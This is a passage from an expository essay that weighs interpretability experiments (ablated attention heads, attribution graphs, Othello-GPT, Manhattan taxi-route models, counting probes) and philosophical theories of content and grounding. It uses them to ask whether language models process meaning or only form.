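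They gave four models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, a numbered list of ten words followed by a second list to complete. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, opposites, capitalised versions or exact copies. In one task, the "words" were random tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts, and the researchers left out pairs of different words that began with the same token. They then ablated the heads with the highest scores of each kind. Llama-2 gave the clearest results:

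| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, opposites | much worse | about the same |
| Copying nonsense | about the same | fails |
| Copying English words | about the same | about the same |

Each ablation spared the task that the other damaged, so translation is probably not just harder. If it were, we might expect it to suffer first whichever heads were removed. Copying English words survived both ablations, presumably because either kind of head can do it.

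When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked Llama-2 to copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and "in many cases" became "many times". It also dropped the phrase "not without pleasure", losing some of the meaning. When asked to copy a short Python loop, Llama-3 wrote different code that did the same thing. The other three models tried but got the code wrong.

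The separation was less clean in OLMo-2 and Pythia. In OLMo-2, removing concept heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense. In Pythia, removing token heads also made the model worse at translation, synonyms and opposites, and its paraphrases were much poorer. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. If so, a model may need to train on a lot of text before it develops separate heads for meaning.

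The concept heads also work across languages. While Llama-2 was translating a word from Japanese into Chinese, Feucht and colleagues patched in the outputs of 80 concept heads from another run, in which the model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. Llama-2 then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Patching a different set of heads, which carry information about the task, changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

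This helps address the earlier worry that a model might turn every language into something like English and then process the English by its form. If concept heads carried only the form of English words, Llama-2 should have reproduced a sentence's wording when it used them to copy the sentence. It changed the wording but kept most of the sense. The heads seem to carry something other than tokens that "in many cases" and "many times" have in common.

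Someone who favours Titus's Statistical Hypothesis could say that what they have in common is the contexts in which people use them. The experiment doesn't rule this out, and it covers only words and short phrases. A model could translate every word of "The dog bit the man" this way without working out who was bitten.

### Attribution graphs

Both of the studies above focused on attention heads and mostly didn't examine the model's neurons. Another method is to train a replacement model made of features like those of a sparse autoencoder, then build an attribution graph, which traces how those features lead to the answer on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

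Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it explains the original model only to the extent that the two work alike. Franco and colleagues add that learned features of this kind can be unstable, and that the graphs don't show which attention heads and groups of neurons carry out each step.

Lindsey and colleagues used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could reach "Austin" in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could rely on a learned association between Dallas and Austin. To tell these apart, a researcher could replace the model's features for Texas with features for California. A model that relied on the two steps should then answer "Sacramento", which an association between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce.

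Franco and colleagues traced this prompt in Gemma-2 2B, which correctly answers "Austin". They followed the signals that cause each attention head to attend where it does, without using a replacement model. In their account, the model recognised Dallas as a city from the token itself, moved information about "state" to "containing", and then matched "containing" with "Dallas". A signal added at the last word caused one head to attend to "Dallas" for geographic associations, and this head then moved "Austin" to the end of the sentence. They describe no separate step for Texas. Gemma may have used only the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, or it may have gone through Texas in its neurons, which their method doesn't trace back.

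They also traced how mGPT, a multilingual model, performs the indirect-object task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The languages shared components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language, and more closely related languages had more similar circuits. A circuit diagram showing only the components would have made the computation look more similar across languages than it was.

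### How far tracing reaches

By late 2026, researchers could trace parts of a computation automatically and much faster than Wang's team could in 2022. Franco and colleagues' method needs only one ordinary run of the model per prompt. Interpreting the result is still difficult, and seems to get harder as models get larger. By their statistical test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test was lenient, since a signal passed if a short description matched the inputs that produce it better than it matched random inputs.

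Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on narrow tasks such as subtraction and multiple-choice science questions. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* warned that as models grow, our understanding of how they work could fall further behind what they can do. Nobody has traced from beginning to end how a leading model holds a conversation or proves a theorem. For now, tracing can settle whether a model uses meaning in a few well-chosen cases, but we need other methods to judge how typical those cases are.

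### More than one circuit for the same answer

Even in GPT-2 Small, different methods find different circuits for the same task. Zhang and colleagues compared Wang's circuit with three that automatic methods had found. They measured the automatic ones in edges, which are connections between components:

| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
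| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The correct answers give little reason to prefer one circuit to another. The errors distinguish the circuits better, though no circuit reproduces even half of them. The results also depend on the method of ablation. When Zhang and colleagues filled in the missing parts with values from another sentence instead of an average, the hand-found circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers dropped to about 91%.

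Describing what a circuit does raises a similar problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a result by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm. So a researcher who has found the right components may still describe them wrongly, as the three-step description of the indirect-object circuit shows.

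Sun and Toneva test whether two models use the same algorithm, without needing to identify it. They create variants of each model by making harmless changes to its unimportant components, then check whether activations are as similar between variants of different models as between variants of the same model. They first tried this on 600 small networks that checked whether a list contained each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and all were more than 96% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting methods matched each other at 0.43 on average, but matched the counting methods at only 0.01.

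They then applied the test to the indirect-object task. GPT-2 models of different sizes matched each other well, with an average score of 0.73, and so did Pythia models, with an average of 0.92. The average between the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. Two models can therefore complete the sentence about Mary and John equally well but compute the answer differently, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

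We don't always have to choose between these rival explanations to test for semantic sensitivity. If every circuit that fits GPT-2 Small's behaviour picks the name by repetition and position, we can conclude that the model relies on form without knowing which circuit is correct. The choice matters when one candidate uses form and another uses meaning. For example, the answer "Austin" fits both the shortcut from Dallas to Austin and the route through Texas. We would need a test like the change from Texas to California to show whether the longer route contributes to the answer.

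## Deciding what the state represents

A researcher can know that a model uses a state, and even how the model computes it, without knowing what the state represents. Philosophers call this problem the indeterminacy of content and often illustrate it with a frog. Some state of the frog's brain makes the frog snap when a fly goes past. That state might represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing. Where frogs live, the three usually occur together, so the frog's everyday behaviour fits all three descriptions.

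We can separate them with cases in which only some of the descriptions apply:

| What we show the frog | Small, dark and moving? | A fly? | Food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead pellet rolling past | yes | no | no |
| A dead fly lying still | no | yes | yes |
| A white moth fluttering past | no | no | yes |

If the state occurs only for the pellet, we know what sets it off but not yet what it represents. On the view that Williams takes from Shea, frogs kept the habit of snapping because it got them food, so this frog has mistaken a pellet for food. Someone else could say that the state correctly represented a small dark moving thing and that the frog was just unlucky, and this account predicts the same snap.

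Grzankowski is fairly optimistic about such disputes. He thinks researchers have made progress on what toads represent by combining more creative hypotheses with more specific experiments, and he expects interpretability research to narrow the options in a similar way. Coelho Mollo and Millière are less troubled by any remaining ambiguity. They regard theories of content as scientific theories that have to explain behaviour, and they think traditional metaphysical worries about determinacy are misguided.

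Language models add a complication because their information about the world comes through text. Landau and Keren point out that the causal path from a dog to a brain state runs through reflected light and an image on the retina, and that causation alone doesn't single out the dog as what the state represents. For a model, the path is longer. It might run from a dog bite to a reporter, then to a sentence, and then to an activation. The activation could represent the actual victim, the victim's role in a story that may not be true, or an arrangement of words.

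### "Black" or "mine"

Othello-GPT's states track whether a disc is "mine" (the current player's) rather than whether it is black, since they reverse when the turn passes to the other player and the disc is unchanged. But other interpretations also fit. The current player's discs are always the same colour as the next disc played, so no game of Othello can separate "mine" from "matches the next disc". The list of moves also determines the whole board, so a state that reliably tracks the disc on E6 also tracks some complicated fact about the list. No list of moves leads to the impossible boards, so the edited model's success with them is easier to explain if its states represent squares and discs.

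It is less clear which squares and discs these are. Grzankowski asks how the model could indicate a board when it never receives input from one, and suggests that it may represent the Othello board in general, as something abstract. This suggestion fits the model trained on random games, since a program generated those games and nobody moved any discs. However, the program presumably kept a board in its own memory, and the model might represent that board instead. The other model was trained on championship games that people had played in real matches. If what a state represents depends on what caused the training text, the two models' states might represent different things, and we couldn't discover this by comparing their activations.

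### Two mortgage models

Differences in what a state represents can matter in practice. Grzankowski imagines two models that make mortgage decisions, neither of which has approved any Hispanic American applicants. One is sensitive to a bizarre, financially irrelevant property that, by a fluke, all the Hispanic American applicants have and no other applicants do. The other represents race and ethnicity and uses those representations in its decisions. He thinks both models should be shut down, but that only the second is implementing racism, and that this difference is morally relevant in itself.

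Both models reject these applicants now, but if the fluke ends, the model that follows the odd property will start approving Hispanic American applicants who lack it and rejecting other people who have it, while the model that represents ethnicity will go on discriminating. A researcher can test for this in advance with invented applications. If the odd property is a house number divisible by seven, she can give a Hispanic American applicant the number 20 and someone else the number 21, and see which of them each model rejects.

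In real cases, postcodes often correlate with ethnicity for historical reasons rather than by chance. Suppose a model is trained on the past decisions of prejudiced lenders and learns to use postcodes because they help predict whom those lenders rejected. Testing it on invented applications would show that it responds to postcodes, but by Dretske's standard we also have to ask why training recruited the state. If postcodes predicted rejections only because they indicated ethnicity, then arguably the state represents ethnicity, and misrepresents a white applicant who lives on the same street. This would put the model closer to the one that represents ethnicity, even though its input never includes an applicant's ethnicity.

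### The vector grounding problem

The mortgage example assumes that a model could represent ethnicity itself, and not just the words and numbers that go with it. The vector grounding problem is whether a language model's states can be about anything beyond text without a human interpreter. It descends from Stevan Harnad's 1990 question of how the symbols in older AI programs could have any meaning of their own if the programs connected them only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask this about the vectors in a language model, in a paper they first circulated in 2023 and published in final form in February 2026.

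They find that researchers use the word "grounding" for five different relations:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | the system's own sensory representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | information about dogs in a database |

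They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, which still needs its own connection to the world. This applies even to Harnad's own solution, which connects symbols to sensory representations. An image of a dog inside a system still needs some connection to dogs. If the image represents dogs because it resembles them, then the resemblance grounds it. They allow a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in how people reason with them.

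They count a state as referentially grounded if it carries information about something in the world and if evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information. They think text can supply the information, because people write about a world they perceive and act in, and patterns in their writing carry information about that world. This connection is indirect, but people are also connected only indirectly to many of the things they think about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because they have learned about it from others.

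Selection is the harder condition. Their main argument, like Williams's, relies on the further training that developers give chatbots. In a simplified example, judges always prefer whichever of two answers has more truth and fewer falsehoods, so training favours internal states that help the model match the facts. The model can still make mistakes, since a state whose function is to track uranium can sometimes do so badly. Both arguments are most convincing for subjects that real judges know well.

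They argue more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model that memorised what follows each description would need much more capacity than one that worked out the situation and predicted from that. Training should therefore tend to favour states that track who the victim is, however the text is worded. Othello-GPT is their best example, but they expect this to happen only in limited domains, since most text doesn't follow rules as strict as those of a board game.

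Cameras and robot bodies are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. CLIP takes in pictures, but it is a poor candidate because its training rewards only matching them with captions. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks down instructions for a robot to carry out, but the robot adds nothing to the model's grounding because its successes and failures never change the model's weights. In a 2026 essay, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer robot models that differ because their training favours states that help them act successfully.

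The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects to the argument from further training. He thinks it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure, which isn't what makes language models so impressive, decided whether a model's states were about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states are about anything is a separate matter from how impressive the system is. Many simple organisms have states that are about something, and a system could produce impressive text without having any such states.

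### Five positions, and a sixth

Some other writers think a text-trained model can't refer to anything, while others think it refers without special training. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts their views into five positions and adds his own. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text (someone who buys a car buys a vehicle), from referential semantics, which concerns what the text is about.

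| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | no | no |
| Relations only | yes | no |
| Matching structure | yes | yes, because the model's internal structure matches the world's |
| Chains of use | yes | yes, because the model's words come from people who use them to refer |
| Chatbots only | yes | only in chatbots, which learn from human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | yes | yes, through both matching structure and chains of use |

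Bender and Koller hold that language models have only form. Søgaard suspects that people who say this would, if pressed, accept that models learn inferential relations, because models are so good at recognising synonyms and what follows from what. The disagreement with the next position may then be mostly about what to call semantics. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues instead that the same words can express different things on different occasions, so the speaker's intentions have to settle which meaning is right, and that language models lack the necessary attitudes. Even if this is true of the words a model writes, its internal states could still represent something, as a frog's do without any intention to communicate.

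Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, whom Søgaard places under "relations only", think that an expression's meaning comes from its role among other expressions. They point out that many meaningful terms have no discernible referent. This view makes it much easier to see how a model could learn meaning from text, but relations alone can leave open which things the words stand for. For example, rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees or reflecting it across either long diagonal turns every legal game into another legal game. There are therefore at least four ways to match the model's 60 move names to squares on a real board, and all of them fit the rules equally well. If the games are random, they also fit the statistics equally well. "E3" names a particular square because of how people use the label. Ordinary language has many more relations and much less symmetry, so the problem is presumably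 smaller, but it's hard to see how relations alone could remove it.

People who favour matching structure think such relations can do much to settle what a state represents. Researchers can line up the vectors for words in two languages without a dictionary, because the words have similar relations in both. They can also map a language model's vectors onto an image model's. Søgaard calls this "weak" reference, since it connects words to another representation of the world and not to the world itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière would presumably say that it doesn't solve the grounding problem. Landau and Keren also warn that similar structure in two models doesn't establish what either one represents. They cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity. When Gröger's team controlled for this, many previously reported similarities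 between models disappeared.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen are externalists, who explain what a word refers to by the chain of people who have used it. Someone is called James because his parents gave him that name and other people picked it up, not because he fits a description. A model that learns the name from those people's writing might become part of the same chain. Søgaard describes a similar account from a 2021 book by Cappelen and Dever, in which a risk model's output "high risk" gets its meaning partly from the people who applied that label to the training cases. On this view, a mortgage model's output could mean "high risk" even if the internal state that produced it represented ethnicity.

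In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever deny that there is a symbol grounding problem, which fits their method of starting from simple observations. If ChatGPT plainly understands a question about Paris, it must already have whatever it needs to understand that question. Anyone who doubts that ChatGPT understands the question will still want to know what connects the model to Paris.

Søgaard objects that chains of use make reference too easy. Suppose two models learn from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on the word "slams" and the other on the word "Benny". The first seems to understand the sentence better, yet both have the same connection to the people who wrote the text. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have that connection too. An externalist could answer that "door" refers to doors in every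 case and that understanding requires more than reference. That seems right, but it means we can't use this kind of reference to tell whether a model is semantically sensitive.

Søgaard lists Coelho Mollo and Millière under "chatbots only", though they allow that prediction alone may ground some states. He objects that further training might leave an already excellent model unchanged. On the "chatbots only" view, the resulting chatbot would refer and the original model wouldn't, even though their weights were identical. People could then put copies of both online, and only some of the copies would refer, which Søgaard finds absurd. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something close to this. In their variant of the swamp model, next-token training alone happens to produce a chatbot's exact weights. They think any states that owed their grounding to the chatbot's further training would be ungrounded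 in that model.

History can make a difference between otherwise identical things. A perfect forgery of a signature, for example, differs from the original only in who wrote it. But we don't use a signature's authenticity to explain how it behaves, whereas we do want a state's content to help explain what a model does. It is therefore uncomfortable to hold that two models with different histories could do exactly the same things for the same mechanical reasons, but that only one of them does so because of what its states mean.

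### What experiments can settle

Experiments can show which properties a state varies with and which outputs depend on it. Experiments that retrain the model can also show why the state acquired its role. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that any good theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the relevant internal states and help predict the effects of interventions. A theory that did badly on these counts would be much less appealing, so experiments can also give us some reason to prefer one theory to another.

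Measurements of a model's internal computation probably can't show whether a state's content depends on its history, or whether a model's words inherit their reference from human writers. Two people could agree about every measurement of the mortgage models and still disagree about these questions.

Researchers can make progress despite the disagreement by checking models against several theories at once. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from rival theories: carrying information, affecting behaviour, supporting familiar kinds of reasoning, sharing the structure of what is represented, and emerging through selection. They argue that language models meet all five. If so, the case that models represent something doesn't rest on any one theory. The theories could still disagree about what a particular state represents, and Goldstein and Levinstein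 accept that questions remain about which things in the world the models represent.

### Does semantic sensitivity need reference?

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what we gain by showing that a model's states refer if this isn't evidence that the model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière do distinguish reference from understanding. They say that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding anything about them.

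Semantic sensitivity doesn't seem to require reference to particular things either. "The dog bit the man" is an invented example about no actual dog or man, but a reader can still work out who was hurt. The words "and" and "or" don't name anything, but someone who promises you cake and ice cream has promised more than someone who promises cake or ice cream.

To show semantic sensitivity, a state must represent more than the wording. Grzankowski allows that a state could indicate a feature of the text a machine receives. GPT-2 Small's record that "John" occurs twice might then count as a representation, but only of a fact about form, and the octopus could have plenty of states like it. A state that represented the victim in a story, whatever the sentence structure and whether or not the story was true, would be sensitive to more than form. We can test for such a state without first deciding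 whether the model's word "dog" refers to dogs.

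## Judging how far a finding extends

A claim about semantic sensitivity should specify the model, the task and the range of inputs it covers. A model might internally represent the victim of a bite and use that representation to answer who needs a bandage. The same model might not represent who owes whom money, and it might fail to represent the victim when the sentence is sixty words long. Another model might answer the bandage question equally well by using a rule about word order.

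Beckmann and Queloz make a similar point about understanding. They think we should ask which mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, rather than how sophisticated language models are as a class. A model usually uses several mechanisms for the same task.

### Mechanisms running in parallel

Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model develops, so a model often has many for the same task and runs them all at once. For example, when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92 while others work out its final digits, and together they give 95. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, including football, while the name separately raises the score of basketball and lowers the scores of the alternatives. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee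 whose members differ widely in expertise and mostly work alone. Some mechanisms only store memorised passages of text, some rely on shortcuts, and some follow general procedures.

Merullo and others separate these mechanisms by how widely a model relies on them. A small change to a weight raises the model's average error a lot if the model uses that weight for many kinds of input, but hardly at all if it uses the weight for only a few inputs. Removing the rarely used parts mostly stopped models from reciting text word for word and answering factual questions from memory, but largely spared their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage in the prompt.

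Their clearest example of a general procedure comes from a one-layer model that Neel Nanda and others trained to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12. Since 55 + 71 = 126, the right answer is 126 − 113 = 13. The model turned each number into an angle, added the angles, and scored each possible answer c by summing

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five values of k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, so one term alone barely separates it from 13. Larger values of k separate neighbouring numbers better but give high scores to some distant ones. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five.

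The model first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones, then after about 10,000 passes through the data began to get nearly all the new ones right. At several points in training, the researchers removed the general procedure to see how well the memorised answers did alone, then kept only the procedure. The procedure had formed before the model's accuracy on new sums reached its peak, which happened only as training removed the memorised answers. For a while, then, the model had a procedure that works for every sum but still got new sums wrong, so the procedure did not explain the model's answers.

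A mechanism that responds to meaning can also cause mistakes. Researchers have found a circuit that handles syllogisms by their logical form, but mechanisms that respond to content can outweigh it. The model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit. A low score on such a test might show that the model is responding to the content of the premises, or at least to how oddly their words go together, when only their form should matter.

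### Othello-GPT's local rules

Othello-GPT uses its internal board state to choose moves, but Beckmann and Queloz report that Nanda and colleagues saw this reliance weaken in the last few moves of a game. They suggested that simpler heuristics need less computation as the board fills up. With one square left, for instance, a model can usually predict the next move by checking which square nobody has played, without knowing the colour of any disc.

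In 2024, Lin and others found many local rules inside the model. One rule updates particular squares only when someone has just played A4 and certain neighbouring squares are full. Other parts of the model detect patterns of discs that make a move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common late in the game, such as those at the edge. Some researchers conclude that the model has a bag of heuristics rather than a coherent model of the board.

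But a model can use local rules to maintain and read a representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its board state and then using it to predict legal moves. A neuron that responds when the discs make D6 legal depends on the board, even though it covers only one move. The clock neurons, by contrast, would favour an edge square late in the game wherever the discs were. So a long list of local rules doesn't by itself count against semantic sensitivity. It matters what each rule responds to, and how often the rules that don't depend on the board determine the move.

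### Two routes to the same place

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that resembles the matched tests of wording and meaning. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a model that tracks the situation should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, it should allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other.

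They look at long continuations because a single step can be very easy to get right. In Connect Four, players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. If the board had seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program that picked a column at random and kept no record of the board would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

In the main experiment, researchers turned taxi journeys between 4,580 Manhattan intersections into directions such as "East, North" and trained models to predict the next one. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random wandering.

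| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds current intersection | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Some continuations distinguish one place from another, and the last column gives the share of these that the model also used to tell the places apart. All three models performed well by the usual standards, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. But when the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of its turns with other legal turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half of its turns replaced.

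They also drew the map that this last model's routes implied. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the result.

The scores for continuations may make the models look worse than they are. For each pair of routes to the same intersection, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route. The model failed the pair if it gave any turn in any of those continuations a probability of 1% or less after the other route. A model could therefore score 10% and still be right about most streets. But the detours show that the failures matter in practice. The second column shows that even a good probe reveals little about them, because a probe could usually read the intersection from a model that treated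 two arrivals there differently.

Vafa and colleagues gave the same test to the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained. The model trained on random games passed, scoring 98% on different orders of moves that led to the same board and 100% on telling boards apart. The model trained on championship games scored 0% and 27%. The earlier evidence lacked this direct comparison of move orders, though the test measures the models' outputs, not their board states.

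Part of that failure has an innocent explanation. A model that predicts expert play may give a legal but terrible move a probability below 1%, and the order of the moves may hint at how the players will continue. Neither point explains the results of the detour test, in which the researchers replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones. Only 5% of the championship model's games remained legal throughout, compared with 97% for the other model. The two models have the same design and play the same game, but only one seems to track the board reliably in unfamiliar positions.

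The researchers also tested general language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same seatings possible, its judgments about which further statements each set allowed were consistent only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models reached 53%. All eight are now old, so these numbers are a poor guide to current models. The test is still a good one for semantic sensitivity, because two sets of clues that leave the same possibilities open are close to paraphrases.

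### Learning something new from the same state

A model might use a state for the task it learned first and ignore it when learning another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for this with an inductive bias probe. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model a little further on a small sample of games with these labels, and had it predict the labels of other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. If the model uses the board to learn the new task, it should give the same label to games that have reached the same board, and its labels for different boards should vary independently across labellings.

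On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a GPT-style model trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. An untrained model of the same design scored 0.708 and 0.843. Training the model to predict moves did not improve the first score, and it lowered the second.

The model was especially prone to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. After further training to write out the whole board, a model often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Its states may therefore be closer to a representation of the legal next moves than of the full position.

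They found a more dramatic failure with planets. They trained a model on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems until its predictions were almost perfect, then trained it further to predict the strength of gravity on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. The same search found Newton's law when they applied it to a model that had been able to learn from the true masses, positions and velocities.

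These results limit what we can infer from good predictions, but they don't overturn the experiments in which researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. The top moves of the Othello models in the 2025 study were illegal about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for Li and colleagues' model. Further training also changes a model's weights, so it tests what the model learns easily, not what it was using before. The planet experiment shows that the model didn't carry over Newton's law, but the model may have used other facts about orbits, as Kepler did when he predicted them without a law of gravity.

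### Does patchy use count?

One reply to this evidence is that a model can use meaning imperfectly and still be semantically sensitive, since meaning only has to be part of the explanation. If Othello-GPT relies on its internal representation of the board for most of a game and on a shortcut for the last few moves, it is semantically sensitive for most of the game.

Another reply is that people perform unevenly too. Cappelen and Dever point out that children give irrelevant answers, make things up and walk away mid-conversation, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. They also imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans are mindless because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

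Beckmann and Queloz accept that people, like models, rely on shortcuts and competing processes. But they think people can also notice a shortcut and override it, and that people try to explain many facts with a few principles. Models seem to have much less of this central control, so success across many cases gives us less reason to trust a model on the next one than it would for a person.

Both replies rebut the claim that a few failures show a model has no semantic sensitivity, but they don't help predict when the model will fail. They also depend on the model using meaning at least some of the time. That needs separate evidence, because a system that used only shortcuts would also succeed in some cases and fail in others.

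### A correct state behind a wrong answer

Parallel mechanisms can make a model give a wrong answer while one of its internal states is right. Suppose two mechanisms affect a model's answer about who needs a bandage by changing the difference between two logits, "man" minus "dog". A state that represents the victim adds 3 to this difference if the man was bitten and subtracts 3 if the dog was. A shortcut adds 4 if the man was named last and subtracts 4 if the dog was.

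| Sentence | From the victim state | From the shortcut | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | +3 | +4 | +7 | man |
| The man was bitten by the dog. | +3 | −4 | −1 | dog |
| The man bit the dog. | −3 | −4 | −7 | dog |
| The dog was bitten by the man. | −3 | +4 | +1 | man |

The model gets both passive sentences wrong, as it would if it used only the shortcut. Removing the victim state wouldn't change any of the four answers. But the state is right every time, and it makes the model much less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A researcher could discover this by measuring logits, or by weakening the shortcut and checking whether the answers improve.

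*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, May 2026) argues that something similar happens when small models count. When asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet linear probes could read the correct count from its activations, with an R² (where 1 is perfect) above 0.99 in the early and middle layers and 0.93 in the last. The wrong answer seemed to come from the neurons in layer 26, near the end of the model.

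Venkatesh then reworded the instruction in ways that shouldn't matter, and used the logit lens to see which number the activation was closest to before and after layer 26:

| Instruction | Before | After | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Count the number of times…" | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many times does the word…" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The list first, then the question | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally the occurrences…" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
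| "Count 'apple' in…" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With the first wording, the right number ranked first until layer 26 replaced it. With "tally", the model answered correctly although the lens showed 8 before and after that layer. Separating the apples with commas, new lines or vertical bars also produced the right answer.

Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and then overwrites it. The evidence for the first part is weaker than it looks from the probes' scores. Every list used to train the probes contained only the repeated word, so a probe could have scored well by reading the list's length. The lens also showed 10 before layer 26 when the list had 11 or 12 apples, so that number wasn't a reliable count. When Venkatesh replaced the output of layer 26's neurons with their average on lists of ten different words, the answer for ten apples moved from 14 to 11, closer but still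 wrong. Each condition also used only one prompt.

A better test would mix different numbers of other words into the lists, so that a list's length no longer tracked the number of apples. For now, the study is good evidence that wording that doesn't affect the meaning can determine whether a late layer spoils a correct answer, but only suggestive evidence that the model was counting apples.

### Objections to relying on internal evidence

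Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes are too coarse to identify states such as beliefs. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer might accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance would be fairly coherent and would guide her actions, so a similar state in a model might pass the tests that researchers propose for belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe trained to sort true sentences from false ones doesn't test whether a state varies in this way.

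We can test for semantic sensitivity without separating belief from acceptance, since a model could use either state because of what it means. But the objection matters for how far a finding extends. Even if a probe works on short factual sentences, we don't know what the model does in an argument, in a story, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. We can address this by measuring the state in all of these settings while observing the model's behaviour. Friedman and Duede also want to combine tools for studying mechanisms with tests of behaviour across contexts. We still need the internal measurements because we couldn't rule out a mimic without them.

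Cappelen and Dever object more broadly that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with the rules of grammar but who normally talks using quick heuristics. The module only occasionally checks and corrects the heuristics. A brain scan during speech would show the heuristics but not the rules, yet Cappelen and Dever think the speaker is following the rules. They add that the module could just as well be outside the speaker's head, as a linguist who offers corrections.

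To show that it isn't sufficient, they consider a researcher who finds the picture that most activates some part of an image-recognition model and says it shows a dog's snout. The picture is only an arrangement of pixels, which the researcher interpreted as a snout. Similarly, if the neurons that fired when you thought about Aristotle formed the shape of Argentina, you wouldn't be thinking about Argentina.

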